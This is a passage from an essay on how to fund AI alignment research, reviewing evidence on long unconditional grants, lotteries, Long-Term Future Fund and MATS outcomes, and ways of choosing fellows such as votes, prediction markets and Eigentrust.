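A more hopeful interpretation is that five guaranteed years might feel more like tenure than like a research grant to an independent researcher. The grant covers their living costs and, unlike the untenured professors, they have no employer who could dismiss them while it is running. Nobody in the survey was in this position. If this interpretation is right, what happens after the grant may matter as much as its length, and a donor might do more good by copying Howard Hughes's phase-down than by adding a year at the start. Six months' pay after a failed renewal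 would cost $37,500 at a salary of $75,000.

Only 3.3% of the professors who were emailed the survey completed it, although those 4,175 resembled the others in funding and publications. The grants were hypothetical, and professors may not know what they would do with real ones. Every grant could pay for any research the professor liked, so the survey provides much evidence about the effects of length and size but none about the effect of dropping conditions.

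The effects were also small. Changes of the size funders normally make, 15% to 30%, moved the share choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. A donor who advertises five years of freedom may attract different applicants but see little change in how each of them works.

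Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in new directions. This may be because new projects need scarce inputs, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, which limits how much money a scientist can usefully spend on them at first. This gives donors who want new directions some reason to give modest sums to several people, though less reason in theoretical work, where the main input is the researcher's own time.

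Professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would have given up only about $50,000, from a grant averaging nearly $800,000, to have another year to spend the rest. But most professors have a salary whether or not they win a grant. For someone who lives on the grant, the trade is different because each extra year costs them a year's living expenses.

### What scientists say about complete freedom

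Scientists sound much more eager to change their research when offered more than a single grant. Fast Grants, which Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to set up, funded COVID-19 research and told its first recipients within 48 hours. Recipients had to do little more than publish openly and send a one-paragraph update each month, and they could move the money to any other COVID-19 research, according to a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*.

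Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 64% of the grant recipients surveyed said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant. The founders also asked recipients how unrestricted, permanent funding would affect their research in general, and 78% said they would change it a lot. They mentioned more ambitious programmes, new topics, and hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

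Only 81 people answered that question, and they were replying to a funder who had just given them money and was known to dislike the usual system. Still, their answers are compatible with the small effects that Myers and Tham found. A scientist with one long grant depends on the next funder and on colleagues who decide about promotions, while permanent funding would remove most of that pressure. A two-year fellowship is much more like the single grant than like permanent funding.

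It may also be expensive to move scientists who have settled on a topic. Using NIH data, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that it took substantial funding to get scientists to change direction even slightly. Alignment theorists have less equipment to replace and fewer staff to retrain, but they still have to learn a new subject and give up a reputation in the old one.

Long and flexible funding has been tried outside Howard Hughes, but without a comparison group. In the 1980s the oil company BP paid for a unit called Venture Research, where the physicist Donald Braben looked for scientists with radical ideas and funded them without conventional peer review. Braben's long account of its successes usefully describes how to run such a scheme, but it can't show what the same scientists would have done on ordinary grants. He also isn't the ideal judge of how they did, because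 he chose them.

The Arc Institute, a biomedical organisation that opened with $650m in pledges, is a larger attempt. Fortune (2023) reports that it pays scientists for eight years without tying the money to a project. Arc began in 2021, so nobody can judge a complete term before 2029.

### How funders treat risky work

Scientists who worry that they will lose their funding if a risky project fails seem to be right. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which of 103,164 NIH project grants from 1980 to 2015 the agency renewed. They measured risk in four ways because there is no agreed definition.

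| Sign of a risky grant | Fall in the renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest |
|---|---|
| Its papers did extremely well or extremely badly | 9.5 percentage points |
| Its papers disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| The scientist moved away from their previous research | 6.9 points |
| The topic differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points |

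These differences are large, given that fewer than half of the grants were renewed. The penalty was greater for inexperienced scientists and in newer areas of research, which describes much of alignment research. The authors adjusted for differences between scientists, grants and institutions, but risky projects may also have been worse in ways they couldn't measure. Some penalty might be sensible, but the authors suspect it is too large, partly because the risky grants that were renewed led to papers cited by more patents.

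Projects on novel topics, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. A project can be novel without being very risky, for example if it applies a reliable method to something nobody has studied. Donors who want to fund unfamiliar approaches to alignment may therefore find many that ordinary reviewers would also accept. The researchers most at risk of losing funding are those whose projects may produce no results.

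Some evidence links novel grants to more heavily cited papers. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, used software to compare the summaries of 170,000 American grants with those of earlier ones, then counted citations to the resulting papers. From the least to the most novel end of their scale, citations per paper rose from about 29 to 76 at the National Science Foundation and from about 40 to 56 at the NIH. Novel grants produced about as many papers as the others.

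But all their measures together explained only 10% to 13% of the differences in citations, so novelty is a poor guide to how any one project will do. The software could also detect only unusual combinations of topics in a few paragraphs of text. Most importantly, every grant in the data had already passed a review panel, so the results support funding novel ideas that experts find plausible but provide very little evidence about novel ideas that experts would have turned down.

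Reviewers often disagree about unconventional ideas. *Choose Your Moments* notes that novel proposals are less likely to get consistently high scores, while agencies typically rank proposals by their average score. If three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 2 and another 7, 7 and 7, the second wins, although two of the three preferred the first. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks affected its score more than its strengths did. Lightcone Commons avoids the averaging problem because one enthusiastic evaluator backed by a donor can get a project funded.

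Reviewers have some ability to recognise good research. Williams, in *Study*, reports an analysis in which the NIH grants with the best scores went on to produce the most papers, citations and patents. But reviewers can be good at predicting which projects will do well on average and still undervalue the ones that will probably fail. A donor who skips review to help these riskier projects loses some useful information about which projects are likely to do well.

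### Lotteries

All these comparisons would be more convincing if funders chose recipients at random. A few now do this in part by removing weak proposals and drawing lots among the rest, so the applicants who lose the draw make a good comparison group.

New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. The winners published 5% fewer papers than the losers, and their work received 6% more citations. With so few people, the true effect on papers could plausibly have been anything from a 33% fall to a 39% rise. HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, calls the results inconclusive. They are just about compatible with an effect as large as the Howard Hughes estimate, and the trial ended before most of that effect would have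 appeared.

The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme is more relevant to alignment because its grants are small, at €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Applicants are anonymous at first, a jury picks the proposals worth funding, and a partial lottery decides among them. The fund tells everyone in advance that failure is acceptable. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation in which the consultancy Technopolis compared the programme with the fund's conventional grants.

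Citations varied more among the 1000 Ideas projects, as would be expected if they were riskier. About a quarter of recipients said they had failed to achieve their original aims. Most recipients had no trouble publishing anyway, because they had found a new method or followed an unexpected result. The evaluation can't show whether this was due to the lottery, the anonymity or the kind of person who applies. It does suggest that a funder can get risky research without paying for five years of it, if it makes clear that failure is allowed. Recipients still had to persuade a jury that their idea was plausible, but they felt less need to pretend they knew how it would turn out.

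Lotteries may also bring in people who wouldn't otherwise apply. After the British Academy introduced a lottery for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100 in the most recent round. By January 2025, more than 40 independent researchers had received grants through it. This is encouraging for people without an institution, but more applicants also means more people writing proposals that don't get funded.

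A German funder for innovation in higher education reduced that problem by holding the lottery before the peer review. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025). The researchers who studied the change say it can reduce the work of applying.

CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for research organisations, says that the effects of lotteries are still largely unknown. None of these schemes randomly assigned some winners to work freely and others to follow a plan. They can help show what funding does, or who gets it, but estimating the effect of removing the conditions still means comparing different programmes and assuming that their scientists are similar enough.

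### From biology laboratories to alignment

The Howard Hughes results come from scientists who had already run a laboratory and published important work without their former supervisors. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to less exceptional people. In alignment, the nearest equivalents are the few researchers with several years of respected independent work. The evidence is a decent reason to give those researchers long, flexible funding, but a much weaker reason to give it to a promising 22-year-old.

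Alignment researchers might benefit sooner than biologists did. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and staff, and other scientists take time to cite the results, whereas a theorist can start on a new problem within a week. But some of the Howard Hughes investigators waited until their first renewal before branching out, apparently to be sure the money would continue. Alignment researchers may not feel very secure relying on new donors' promises, because those donors have no record of renewing anyone, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had one, has closed.

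A donor could solve this by paying all the money at the start. The $600,000 that would pay four people $75,000 a year for two years could instead support one person for eight years, the length of an Arc term. The eight-year grant gives its recipient far more freedom to fail, but its success depends on choosing the right person, and the donor can't stop if the choice was bad. Anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years will also see little point in paying for years six to eight.

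Howard Hughes investigators got frequent criticism from excellent scientists at reviews and annual meetings. Feedback is also essential in Manso's theory, because people without it waste more time on bad ideas. Independent alignment researchers usually have to arrange feedback for themselves. On this point, the evidence supports Gleave and others who favour mentoring.

Rewarding late success is the hardest part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's approach for alignment donors to copy. Capecchi's method could be tested by checking whether it altered the right gene, and after four years even the reviewers who had opposed it could see that it worked. A theory of how to align a superhuman AI may have no such test until somebody builds that AI. Citations aren't a good substitute, since researchers in a small field can cite one another's mistakes for years. Donors can forgive early failures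 as easily as the institute does, but they will often have to decide which later results deserve a reward while experts still disagree.

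## What exploratory grants have produced in alignment

In 2024 somebody on LessWrong wrote that AI safety grantmakers should "let the money flow". The writer believed that thousands of talented young researchers had decent ideas but probably couldn't prove it to a funder, and that they would be a tenth as productive in a big nonprofit. The writer therefore wanted funders to give money to anyone with an idea and ask no questions.

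One reply came from a researcher who had benefited a lot from early-career funding and felt bad about disagreeing. The researcher called grantmaking a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide coins among slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. The researcher argued that grantmakers had already made many early-career grants, and no field-changing research had come out of them yet. Grantmakers had always expected long odds, so this was only a small reason to expect less in future. But there were other options to try, and more grifters were applying, so the researcher wanted a higher bar for early-career grants without abolishing them.

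Another commenter answered that most of these grants had never tested the idea. The researcher mainly meant upskilling and career-transition grants, especially from the LTFF, and grants that let MATS fellows continue their projects, which seemed to have produced relatively little. Someone who spends five months learning machine learning hasn't had a chance to show what they would do with two years to think.

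### What fifty failures are worth

Nobody in the exchange gave numbers, but hypothetical ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose a donor expects 1 exploratory grant in 50 to produce field-changing research, and holds this view about as firmly as if they had seen one success in 50 grants. Statisticians write this as a Beta(1, 49) distribution, where 1 is the number of successes and 49 is the number of failures. The expected success rate is 1 / (1 + 49), or 2%. After 50 more failures, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 99) and the expected rate falls to 1%.

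A run of 50 failures halves this donor's estimate, but it should not have surprised the donor much. The chance that the first grant fails is 49/50, the chance that the second then fails is 50/51, and so on up to 98/99 for the fiftieth. The product of these chances is 49/99, so the donor should have thought it about as likely as not that all 50 would fail.

The estimate falls less if the failed grants only partly resemble the proposal. A rough way to allow for this is to count each one as a fraction of a failure.

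| How much each failed grant counts | Expected success rate after 50 failures | After 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 in 100 | 1 in 350 |
| As half a failure | 1 in 75 | 1 in 200 |
| As a tenth of a failure | 1 in 55 | 1 in 80 |
| Not at all | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

The last column is there because the LTFF alone made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Many of these, such as the grants for a forecasting platform and for blog readers' meetups, had nothing to do with alignment research. So 300 is too high a count, but anyone who thinks that even a third of them were fair tests should have become much more pessimistic.

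The update also depends on how much evidence supports the starting belief. If the 2% rested on the equivalent of 200 grants instead of 50, 50 full failures would lower it only to 1.6%. Nobody has watched 200 two-year alignment fellowships, so a donor who starts at 2% is mostly guessing and should be quite ready to revise that estimate in light of the record. On the other hand, some of the grants the researcher counted as failures in 2024 were only a year or two old, and the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers.

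The bandit framing also gives donors a reason to try longer fellowships. Donors learn most from the first few grants of an unfamiliar kind, and may reasonably fund some even when they look slightly worse than the alternatives. The researcher agreed that a longer programme would be "a great program to run" but called it a different kind of intervention. By then the two commenters mostly disagreed about which grants to count.

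Testing this approach is slow and expensive, though. Fifty fellows at $75,000 a year for two years would cost $7.5m, and if all of them failed, the donor in the example would still think the next one had a 1% chance of succeeding. Alignment donors therefore can't settle the question by funding a few fellows.

### A programme that would count as a test

The commenter who defended longer funding set out what a proper attempt would need:

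- Fellows would get at least two years for their first exploration, with few required outputs.
- Funders would admit people for how their thinking developed over at least a year of occasional mentoring, with less attention to their agenda. They would renew funding on the same basis.
- Insightful criticism would count for as much as constructive ideas.
- Experienced alignment researchers would do more of the judging, and professional grantmakers less.
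- The programme would ask openly for ideas outside the existing approaches and offer a route to continued funding for them.

Criticism is valuable in alignment because there are a huge number of possible approaches and nobody is making much headway. Ruling out half of them is worth at least as much as adding one more guess. Most funders have no good way to pay for this work, and a fellow who spends two years on it will antagonize several potential referees.

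The commenter imagined giving each established researcher five tokens, each good for two years of someone's salary and possibly more. If twenty researchers received tokens and each fellow cost $75,000 a year, the programme would cost $15m. That is less than half of the LTFF's lifetime grants and about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

This is quite different from giving money to anyone with an idea. An unknown 18-year-old would first have to interest a mentor and keep up the conversation for a year, presumably while supporting themselves. The commenter conceded that they had been defending a better version of the original claim. They also thought alignment was too hard for any of this to be the best use of money, and would rather spend it on delaying advanced AI and making humans smarter.

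The researcher also worried about wasted effort, having spent too long looking for novel ideas while still misunderstanding what makes alignment hard. They expected other newcomers to do the same if a funder asked for novelty, and suggested that people start by building on earlier work in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. The commenter replied that most people who study that work miss its main lessons anyway, and thought it more important for newcomers to keep asking why each question seemed worth investigating.

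Few existing grants come close to the proposed design. A member of the relevant team at Open Philanthropy said in the same discussion that its career-transition grants were one-off by default and mostly lasted less than a year. The team sometimes told recipients funded for independent research that renewal was unlikely. The Long-Term Future Fund once published a fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. The only independent research project on the list was a six-month grant for $60,000 that already named the planned experiments. The only research post on the list that lasted more than a year was a PhD.

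*Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* describes what the short grants were for. Its author had been a software engineer for three or four years, with little or no experience of machine learning. The LTFF paid for five months of study, and the author then won a place at MATS for two months of full-time research. The grant was meant to build the author's alignment skills, not to change the field, and by that standard it worked well.

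### The first speculative grants

The best outside review of LTFF grants is now five years old. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) examined 23 grants from the two rounds in which the fund began making many speculative awards. At least two years had passed since the awards, so most recipients had had time to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
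| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of the six unknown cases succeeded. Sempere's own summary put it lower, at 30% to 40%. He found this a little disappointing but said it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

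He briefly searched Google and two forums for each recipient, and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. When he followed up with some of the recipients he had found nothing about, several turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Outsiders who judge exploratory grants by what is online will therefore miss some of the output, probably including some of the illegible work that supporters of these grants most want to fund.

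The grants also funded many things besides research, so a grant could easily do as well as expected without contributing to progress on alignment. One successful grant gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. A $50,000 grant kept a community centre in Moscow open.

Recipients who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do performed significantly better. Sempere thought this suggested a model where people work for free until they have shown they can do the work, and get paid later. Like prizes, that model excludes anyone who can't afford to work unpaid.

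### John Wentworth and "a sort of tenure"

Wentworth had already done unpaid work before the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave the grant the highest possible score, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report.

Evan Hubinger, a guest manager that round, found the project exciting but said he would have backed Wentworth anyway. He wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure", so they would feel comfortable working on things that others didn't find exciting. His reasoning resembles the case for unconditional grants, although $35,000 would support a researcher only briefly. The fund gave Wentworth another $50,000 later that year.

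Wentworth's project did poorly by the standards of a project grant. Almost two years after he announced it, three researchers who reviewed his theory complained that it still hadn't faced a major experimental test, even though such testing was the original reason for developing it. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks and was trying to find the right answers quickly, without stopping to make each one easy to defend. He admitted that extending his results from infinite systems to finite ones had been harder than he expected.

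By the end of 2023 Wentworth had advanced the theory by developing natural latents, a mathematical account of which facts about a system are worth having a concept for. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly wipe out nearly all information about its earlier state, but the total energy stays the same, and an observer can estimate it from any small part of the box. Wentworth can prove that if such shared information also accounts for everything that distant parts of the system reveal about one another, it captures all the information that travels between them. Any mind that wants to predict the gas, human or not, has reason to keep track of this information.

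In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold and says he is looking for the next one but doesn't yet know what it will look like. Readers disagree about how much progress he has made. One commenter thought the theory was too simple and probably useless, though they hadn't followed it closely since mid-2024. An earlier reviewer credited him with good intuitions and a plan for the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 people now work full-time on the topic, and lists related results by several others.

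After nearly five years, the work has produced some real mathematics and a small group of followers, but there is no agreement about whether it will help with alignment. Wentworth also taught some newer researchers in MATS, which a count of his papers would not include. A donor who had insisted on the tools described in 2021 would probably have stopped funding the work before natural latents were developed.

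### Other researchers the fund kept paying

The LTFF also funded Alexander Turner's research repeatedly. He received about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved $220,000 for another year of his own work. Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, disagreed quite strongly with most of Turner's research directions. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner kept finding something worthwhile in approaches Habryka had expected to be fruitless.

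That is decent evidence for trusting a researcher's choice of topic over a funder's, but it came one grant at a time. The fund could look at what Turner had done with $30,000 before it offered him another $30,000, and it increased the amount only after three years.

Vanessa Kosoy's funding looks more like the proposed design. In a grant covered by the same report, the LTFF gave her $100,000 to cover half her living costs for two years while she worked on a mathematical theory of learning agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, paid the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in 2020. The report doesn't show whether the arrangement worked, and even a funder can be unable to judge what two years of freedom to work on difficult theory has produced. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the central theory and hadn't found anyone else who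 could explain it to him straightforwardly, so he relied on references and on the understanding she showed in other discussions.

The smallest research grant in the 2021 report was $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu for a write-up on how altruism evolved and what that might mean for AI. He had little record in the field, and the fund managers didn't know him. He later worked on self-other overlap at AE Studio. The two topics are fairly obviously connected, but he might well have made the connection without the grant.

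### Who paid for glitch tokens

In a comment on *Alignment Fellowship*, a funder describes a $12,000 grant that seems to have had a much better return. It paid for about a year of study by a mathematician who found glitch tokens, and the resulting post was for a while the third most upvoted piece of research on the Alignment Forum.

Language models read text in chunks called tokens. Developers choose the list of tokens before they train the model, and some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model never learns what to do with them. Rumbelow and Watkins found a set of these tokens, including the username SolidGoldMagikarp, that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave very strangely. When asked to repeat one, a model might insult the user instead. Rumbelow and Watkins also presented a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen output.

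The discoverers said they did this work over two months at SERI MATS, as MATS was then called. The funder didn't name the mathematician, but the description fits Matthew Watkins, and Hachette Australia's *Matthew Watkins* also says he made the discovery while at MATS. MATS lists the post among its fellows' research.

Both accounts can be true. The upskilling grant may have got Watkins to the point where MATS would take him, and MATS then provided a programme and a collaborator. The LTFF could claim a share of the credit too, since it gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022. The $12,000 was therefore only part of what the discovery cost. If each funder counts the whole discovery in its return, it will be counted three times.

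The case supports finding people early and paying them modestly. It also supports mentored programmes, because the result came after two months in one rather than during a year of working alone. Other researchers have since used the result. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a paper for a major language-processing conference, presents automatic methods for finding under-trained tokens in many models. This work is useful for making models reliable, but it isn't the kind of field-wide change that the bandit argument relies on.

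### AFFINE

The most direct recent attempt to fund slow thinking about alignment began as a month-long seminar in a Czech chateau. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), AFFINE sought $179,520 to bring together about 35 technically skilled people to study the hardest parts of alignment and teach one another. Participants didn't need to know anything about AI safety. A private funder covered the seminar in February, and it ran from late April to late May.

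The organisers wanted to follow the seminar with 11 months of funding for about ten of the participants. They estimated that the whole year would cost $1.6m, with the part after the seminar costing roughly $144,000 per fellow. For $240,000 in total, they could have supported three to seven fellows on very small stipends in cheap shared accommodation in Blackpool. They thought it very likely that no fellow would produce a clearly promising result, but expected the funding to produce people who understood the problem and could explain it or start organisations later.

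Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, recommended paying for at least the cheaper version of the year. He argued that learning to approach the problem probably takes several years, and that much of what people gained in a month might therefore be wasted if nothing followed. Johannes Mayer thought the organisers had no model of how to make somebody good at alignment research. In his experience of teaching it, people avoid the hard problems by picking easier ones or studying more mathematics, where the path is clear. The organisers answered that they knew about this and would try to teach the missing skills, but didn't expect most people to acquire them.

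Thirty people took part. AFFINE reported that participants at first refused to believe that nobody would judge them on output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not anything they could make much progress on within a month. This matters for unconditional grants, because removing requirements may do little at first for people who have spent their lives meeting them.

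On average, participants scored the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. The organisers warned against giving these numbers too much weight. The participants had chosen to spend a month there, and they gave the scores only one month after it ended. The supporters' early endorsements aren't fully independent either, since at least five of the people who praised the plan on Manifund later mentored at the seminar, as did Mayer.

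The seminar was cheap, at about $6,000 per participant. The year-long fellowship meant to build on it would be a more relevant experiment, but it still hasn't happened. A donor was willing to pay for the month-long seminar, but the organisers had not found one for the fellowship. In a later funding request, AFFINE planned a second seminar for January and still hoped to start the fellowship. The core team asked for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare.

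### What became of MATS fellows

MATS has much better records than any programme of unconditional grants, because it runs large cohorts and keeps track of them. Since it is a mentored fellowship, those records show what a donor could get from the main alternative to unconditional grants, but not what people do without a mentor.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. In its advertisement for summer 2026, it says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations. An earlier MATS report lists three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them at least partly on pretraining at Anthropic.

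Self-reported outcomes like these usually make a programme look better than it is, because satisfied people are more likely to answer surveys. MATS (2026) gives this warning about its own survey of 123 alumni from late 2025. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) allows a rough check, because its publication records include alumni whether or not they answered the survey. In the two oldest cohorts it covers, all ten survey respondents had published something, compared with 33 of the 51 people in the records. In the next four cohorts, 74% of respondents and 76% of people in the records had published. The survey's bias seems smaller than MATS feared, at least for papers.

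Most of these alumni had published one to three papers. That is respectable for people at the start of a career, but MATS may not have caused it. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, and people who pass such a selective process might have published anyway. MATS found that information in the application form predicted fairly well which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its model correctly identified which was which about three times in four, though MATS tested the model on the same small groups it used to build it.

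The programmes' alumni also overlap. In one manual count of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. A researcher who went through two programmes and had an LTFF grant can be counted in three success rates.

### The missing comparison group

This account includes Wentworth, Turner and Watkins because they are well known. The public record overrepresents successes because few people write about grants that led nowhere, and because Sempere kept his assessments of individual recipients private, partly to avoid embarrassing those who had taken a reasonable risk and failed.

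Survivorship bias can make a useless grant look effective. If 100 of 200 promising people receive a grant, and 3% of each group would do something memorable with or without it, the donor can point to three impressive recipients a few years later. Three people who received no grant did equally well, but they aren't on any list of grantees, so nobody compares the two groups.

The same bias can work against exploratory grants. Someone who remembers meeting many grant recipients who had produced little, as the researcher in the 2024 exchange did, may not ask how many people with ordinary jobs had changed the field by then.

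Funders could build a fairer comparison from records they already have. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* used the Dutch Research Council's rankings to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with nearly equal ones who narrowly missed. MATS could do this with the last people to receive offers and the first on each waiting list. The LTFF's former managers may be able to make an even better comparison. When money became scarce at the end of 2022, the fund raised its funding threshold enough that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The managers could compare those recipients with later applicants who received the same scores but no money.

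Such a comparison might show whether grants help people stay in the field, find jobs or publish. Donors would learn very little from it about breakthroughs, because these are too rare. If a grant doubled a person's chance of a breakthrough from 2% to 4%, a study would need more than 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the LTFF made only about 820 grants in total.

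## Choosing people when there is no proposal to judge

A donor who stops asking for research plans still has to decide whom to fund. The donor behind *Alignment Fellowship* hoped a crowd could pick three fellows at least as well as grantmakers could, and in less time. Readers proposed several other methods, and some funders already use their own. The methods differ in whose knowledge of the candidates they draw on and in how candidates could exploit them.

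### Votes and secret nominations

The donor's plan gave each member of the Alignment Forum one vote, which they could delegate. Members could nominate anyone in the world, including themselves, and the three people with the most votes would get the money. A vote like this gathers a little knowledge from many people. But most voters will know the candidates only from their posts, and a good researcher isn't necessarily good at predicting who else will do good research.

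The plan does a little to spread the money across different schools of thought, although one commenter worried that a plain vote couldn't. Each voter has one vote and there are three fellowships, so any group with more than a quarter of the votes can guarantee its candidate a place by voting together, because three rivals can't all have more than a quarter too. This would help the supporters of an unpopular approach, but it would help a group of friends just as much.

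A bigger worry is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people make it their target. Forum posts are fairly good evidence of how somebody thinks, partly because there is little money in writing them. If popularity could bring $200,000, some people would write to be popular, and others would join only to promote themselves. One commenter thought the vote might work once, but that people would then learn to game it, which would also damage discussion on LessWrong. The donor had considered limiting the vote to people who registered before a certain date, which would keep out new accounts but wouldn't stop candidates from campaigning.

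Even an honest vote tends to overrate the winners, because the highest scores often contain the largest errors in a candidate's favor. If half the variation in scores is error, a candidate who scores 20 points above average is typically only 10 points better than average. Any method that picks the highest of many uncertain scores has this problem.

Another reader suggested that the donor get nominations from about ten wise people who think independently and differ from one another. Each would name one candidate per fellowship and briefly say why. The nominators wouldn't be candidates themselves, and only the donor would know who they were. Three fellowships would produce at most 30 names. The donor would then ask two or three candidates per fellowship for a full application or an interview, so at most nine people would have to spend time applying or interviewing.

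Nominators can use evidence that never appears on a forum, such as who asks good questions in a seminar or who drops a bad idea quickly. If their names are kept secret, candidates can't lobby them, though in a field this small candidates could probably guess a few of the names. But secrecy doesn't stop a nominator from naming a friend or a former student, and it makes such favoritism harder for outsiders to notice. The donor could at least require nominators to say how they know each candidate.

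The donor liked the secrecy but expected to choose the ten nominators mostly by following a consensus about who is wise. If that consensus is wrong about which approaches are worth trying, all ten may make the same mistake.

### Betting on an expert's opinion

The best judges are often too busy to read hundreds of weak applications. A commenter therefore suggested a prediction market in which people would bet on which proposals a respected researcher, such as Yudkowsky or Wentworth, would consider most promising. The market prices would show which proposals bettors thought the researcher was most likely to favor, and the donor would fund those unless the researcher vetoed them.

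The traders would still need a proposal, or at least something to read about each candidate. The expert would probably also have to judge some candidates picked at random, because if they judged only the favourites, nobody could settle the bets on anyone else. If the expert judged a random ten of 200 candidates, the traders would have to be willing to read about the rest.

Candidates could bet on themselves. If a fellowship is worth $200,000, spending $1,000 to push up the price pays off when it raises the chance of winning by more than half a percentage point. Other traders could profit by betting against the inflated price, but few people will study a stranger's research to trade in a small market. The veto should prevent the worst cases. The commenter expected the market to be harder to manipulate than a vote, especially if the expert disagreed with most people.

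Someone else replied that the market would copy the expert's blind spots and that anyone who tried to explore them would lose out. How bad this is depends on what traders are asked to predict. They would have rejected Alexander Turner if asked whether Habryka agreed with his agenda, but might well have picked him if asked whether Habryka would back him anyway. A donor could also run separate markets on several experts who disagree, since each expert would have to read only a few applications.

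### Eigentrust

Eigentrust is a method of calculating ratings in which the ratings a person gives count for more when well-rated people trust them. Each person's rating depends on everyone else's, so the software starts with a guess and updates it until the ratings stop changing.

Suppose A splits their trust equally between B and C, B trusts only C, and C trusts only A. Everyone starts with a third of the total rating. In each round, each person passes their whole rating to the people they trust.

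| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The ratings settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A receives all of C's 0.4, B receives half of A's 0.4, and C receives the other half plus B's 0.2, so another round changes nothing. Only C trusts A, but A still rates highly because C's own rating is high. A newcomer could likewise do well by impressing a single respected researcher, which is harder in a vote.

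The commenter who proposed Eigentrust for the fellowship wanted to ask two questions about each person: how good is their taste in people, strategies and research, and how much would their research agenda change the chance of catastrophe by 2200? The answers about taste would determine how much weight each person's opinion of the agendas received. Someone with excellent judgement but no agenda of their own could then have a lot of influence over who gets funded without receiving any money themselves.

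A closed group can inflate its members' ratings. Suppose D and E join and trust only each other, while C gives 10% of their trust to D and 90% to A. A little trust flows to D and E in every round and none comes back, so they eventually end up with all of it, even though the only trust from outside the pair was C's 10%.

The usual remedy is to take back a fixed share of everyone's rating in each round and return it to a starting group the organiser trusts. If 20% goes back to A, B and C in equal parts, D and E settle at 14% between them, which is still four times the trust that C gave them. If half goes back, they end up with only as much as C gave them, but then the ratings mostly reflect the organiser's choice of starting group.

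The proposal also relied on invitations, which would make it harder to create fake accounts. The first invitations would go to skilled researchers with a range of views about how hard alignment is. Another commenter suggested marking the profile of anyone who strongly endorsed themselves or only a few others. Since the question was about taste in people, anyone who gave uninformative ratings would also show that they didn't deserve a good rating.

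That incentive works best if ratings are public, but few people want to rate a colleague badly in public, particularly one who will soon be rating them. The proposal let reviewers choose who could see each review, including limiting it to the administrators. This should make people more honest, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether two friends had agreed to rate each other highly.

The donor was enthusiastic and thought that grant money would finally give people a reason to fill in the ratings. But it could also lead them to rate dishonestly. The donor wondered about setting the initial ratings from forum upvotes, which would save people time but bring back some of the popularity contest. Eigentrust can also reveal clusters of people who rate one another highly, which is useful whatever the final scores are. A donor who wants approaches that rest on different assumptions could fund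 one person from each cluster.

### One grantmaker or several

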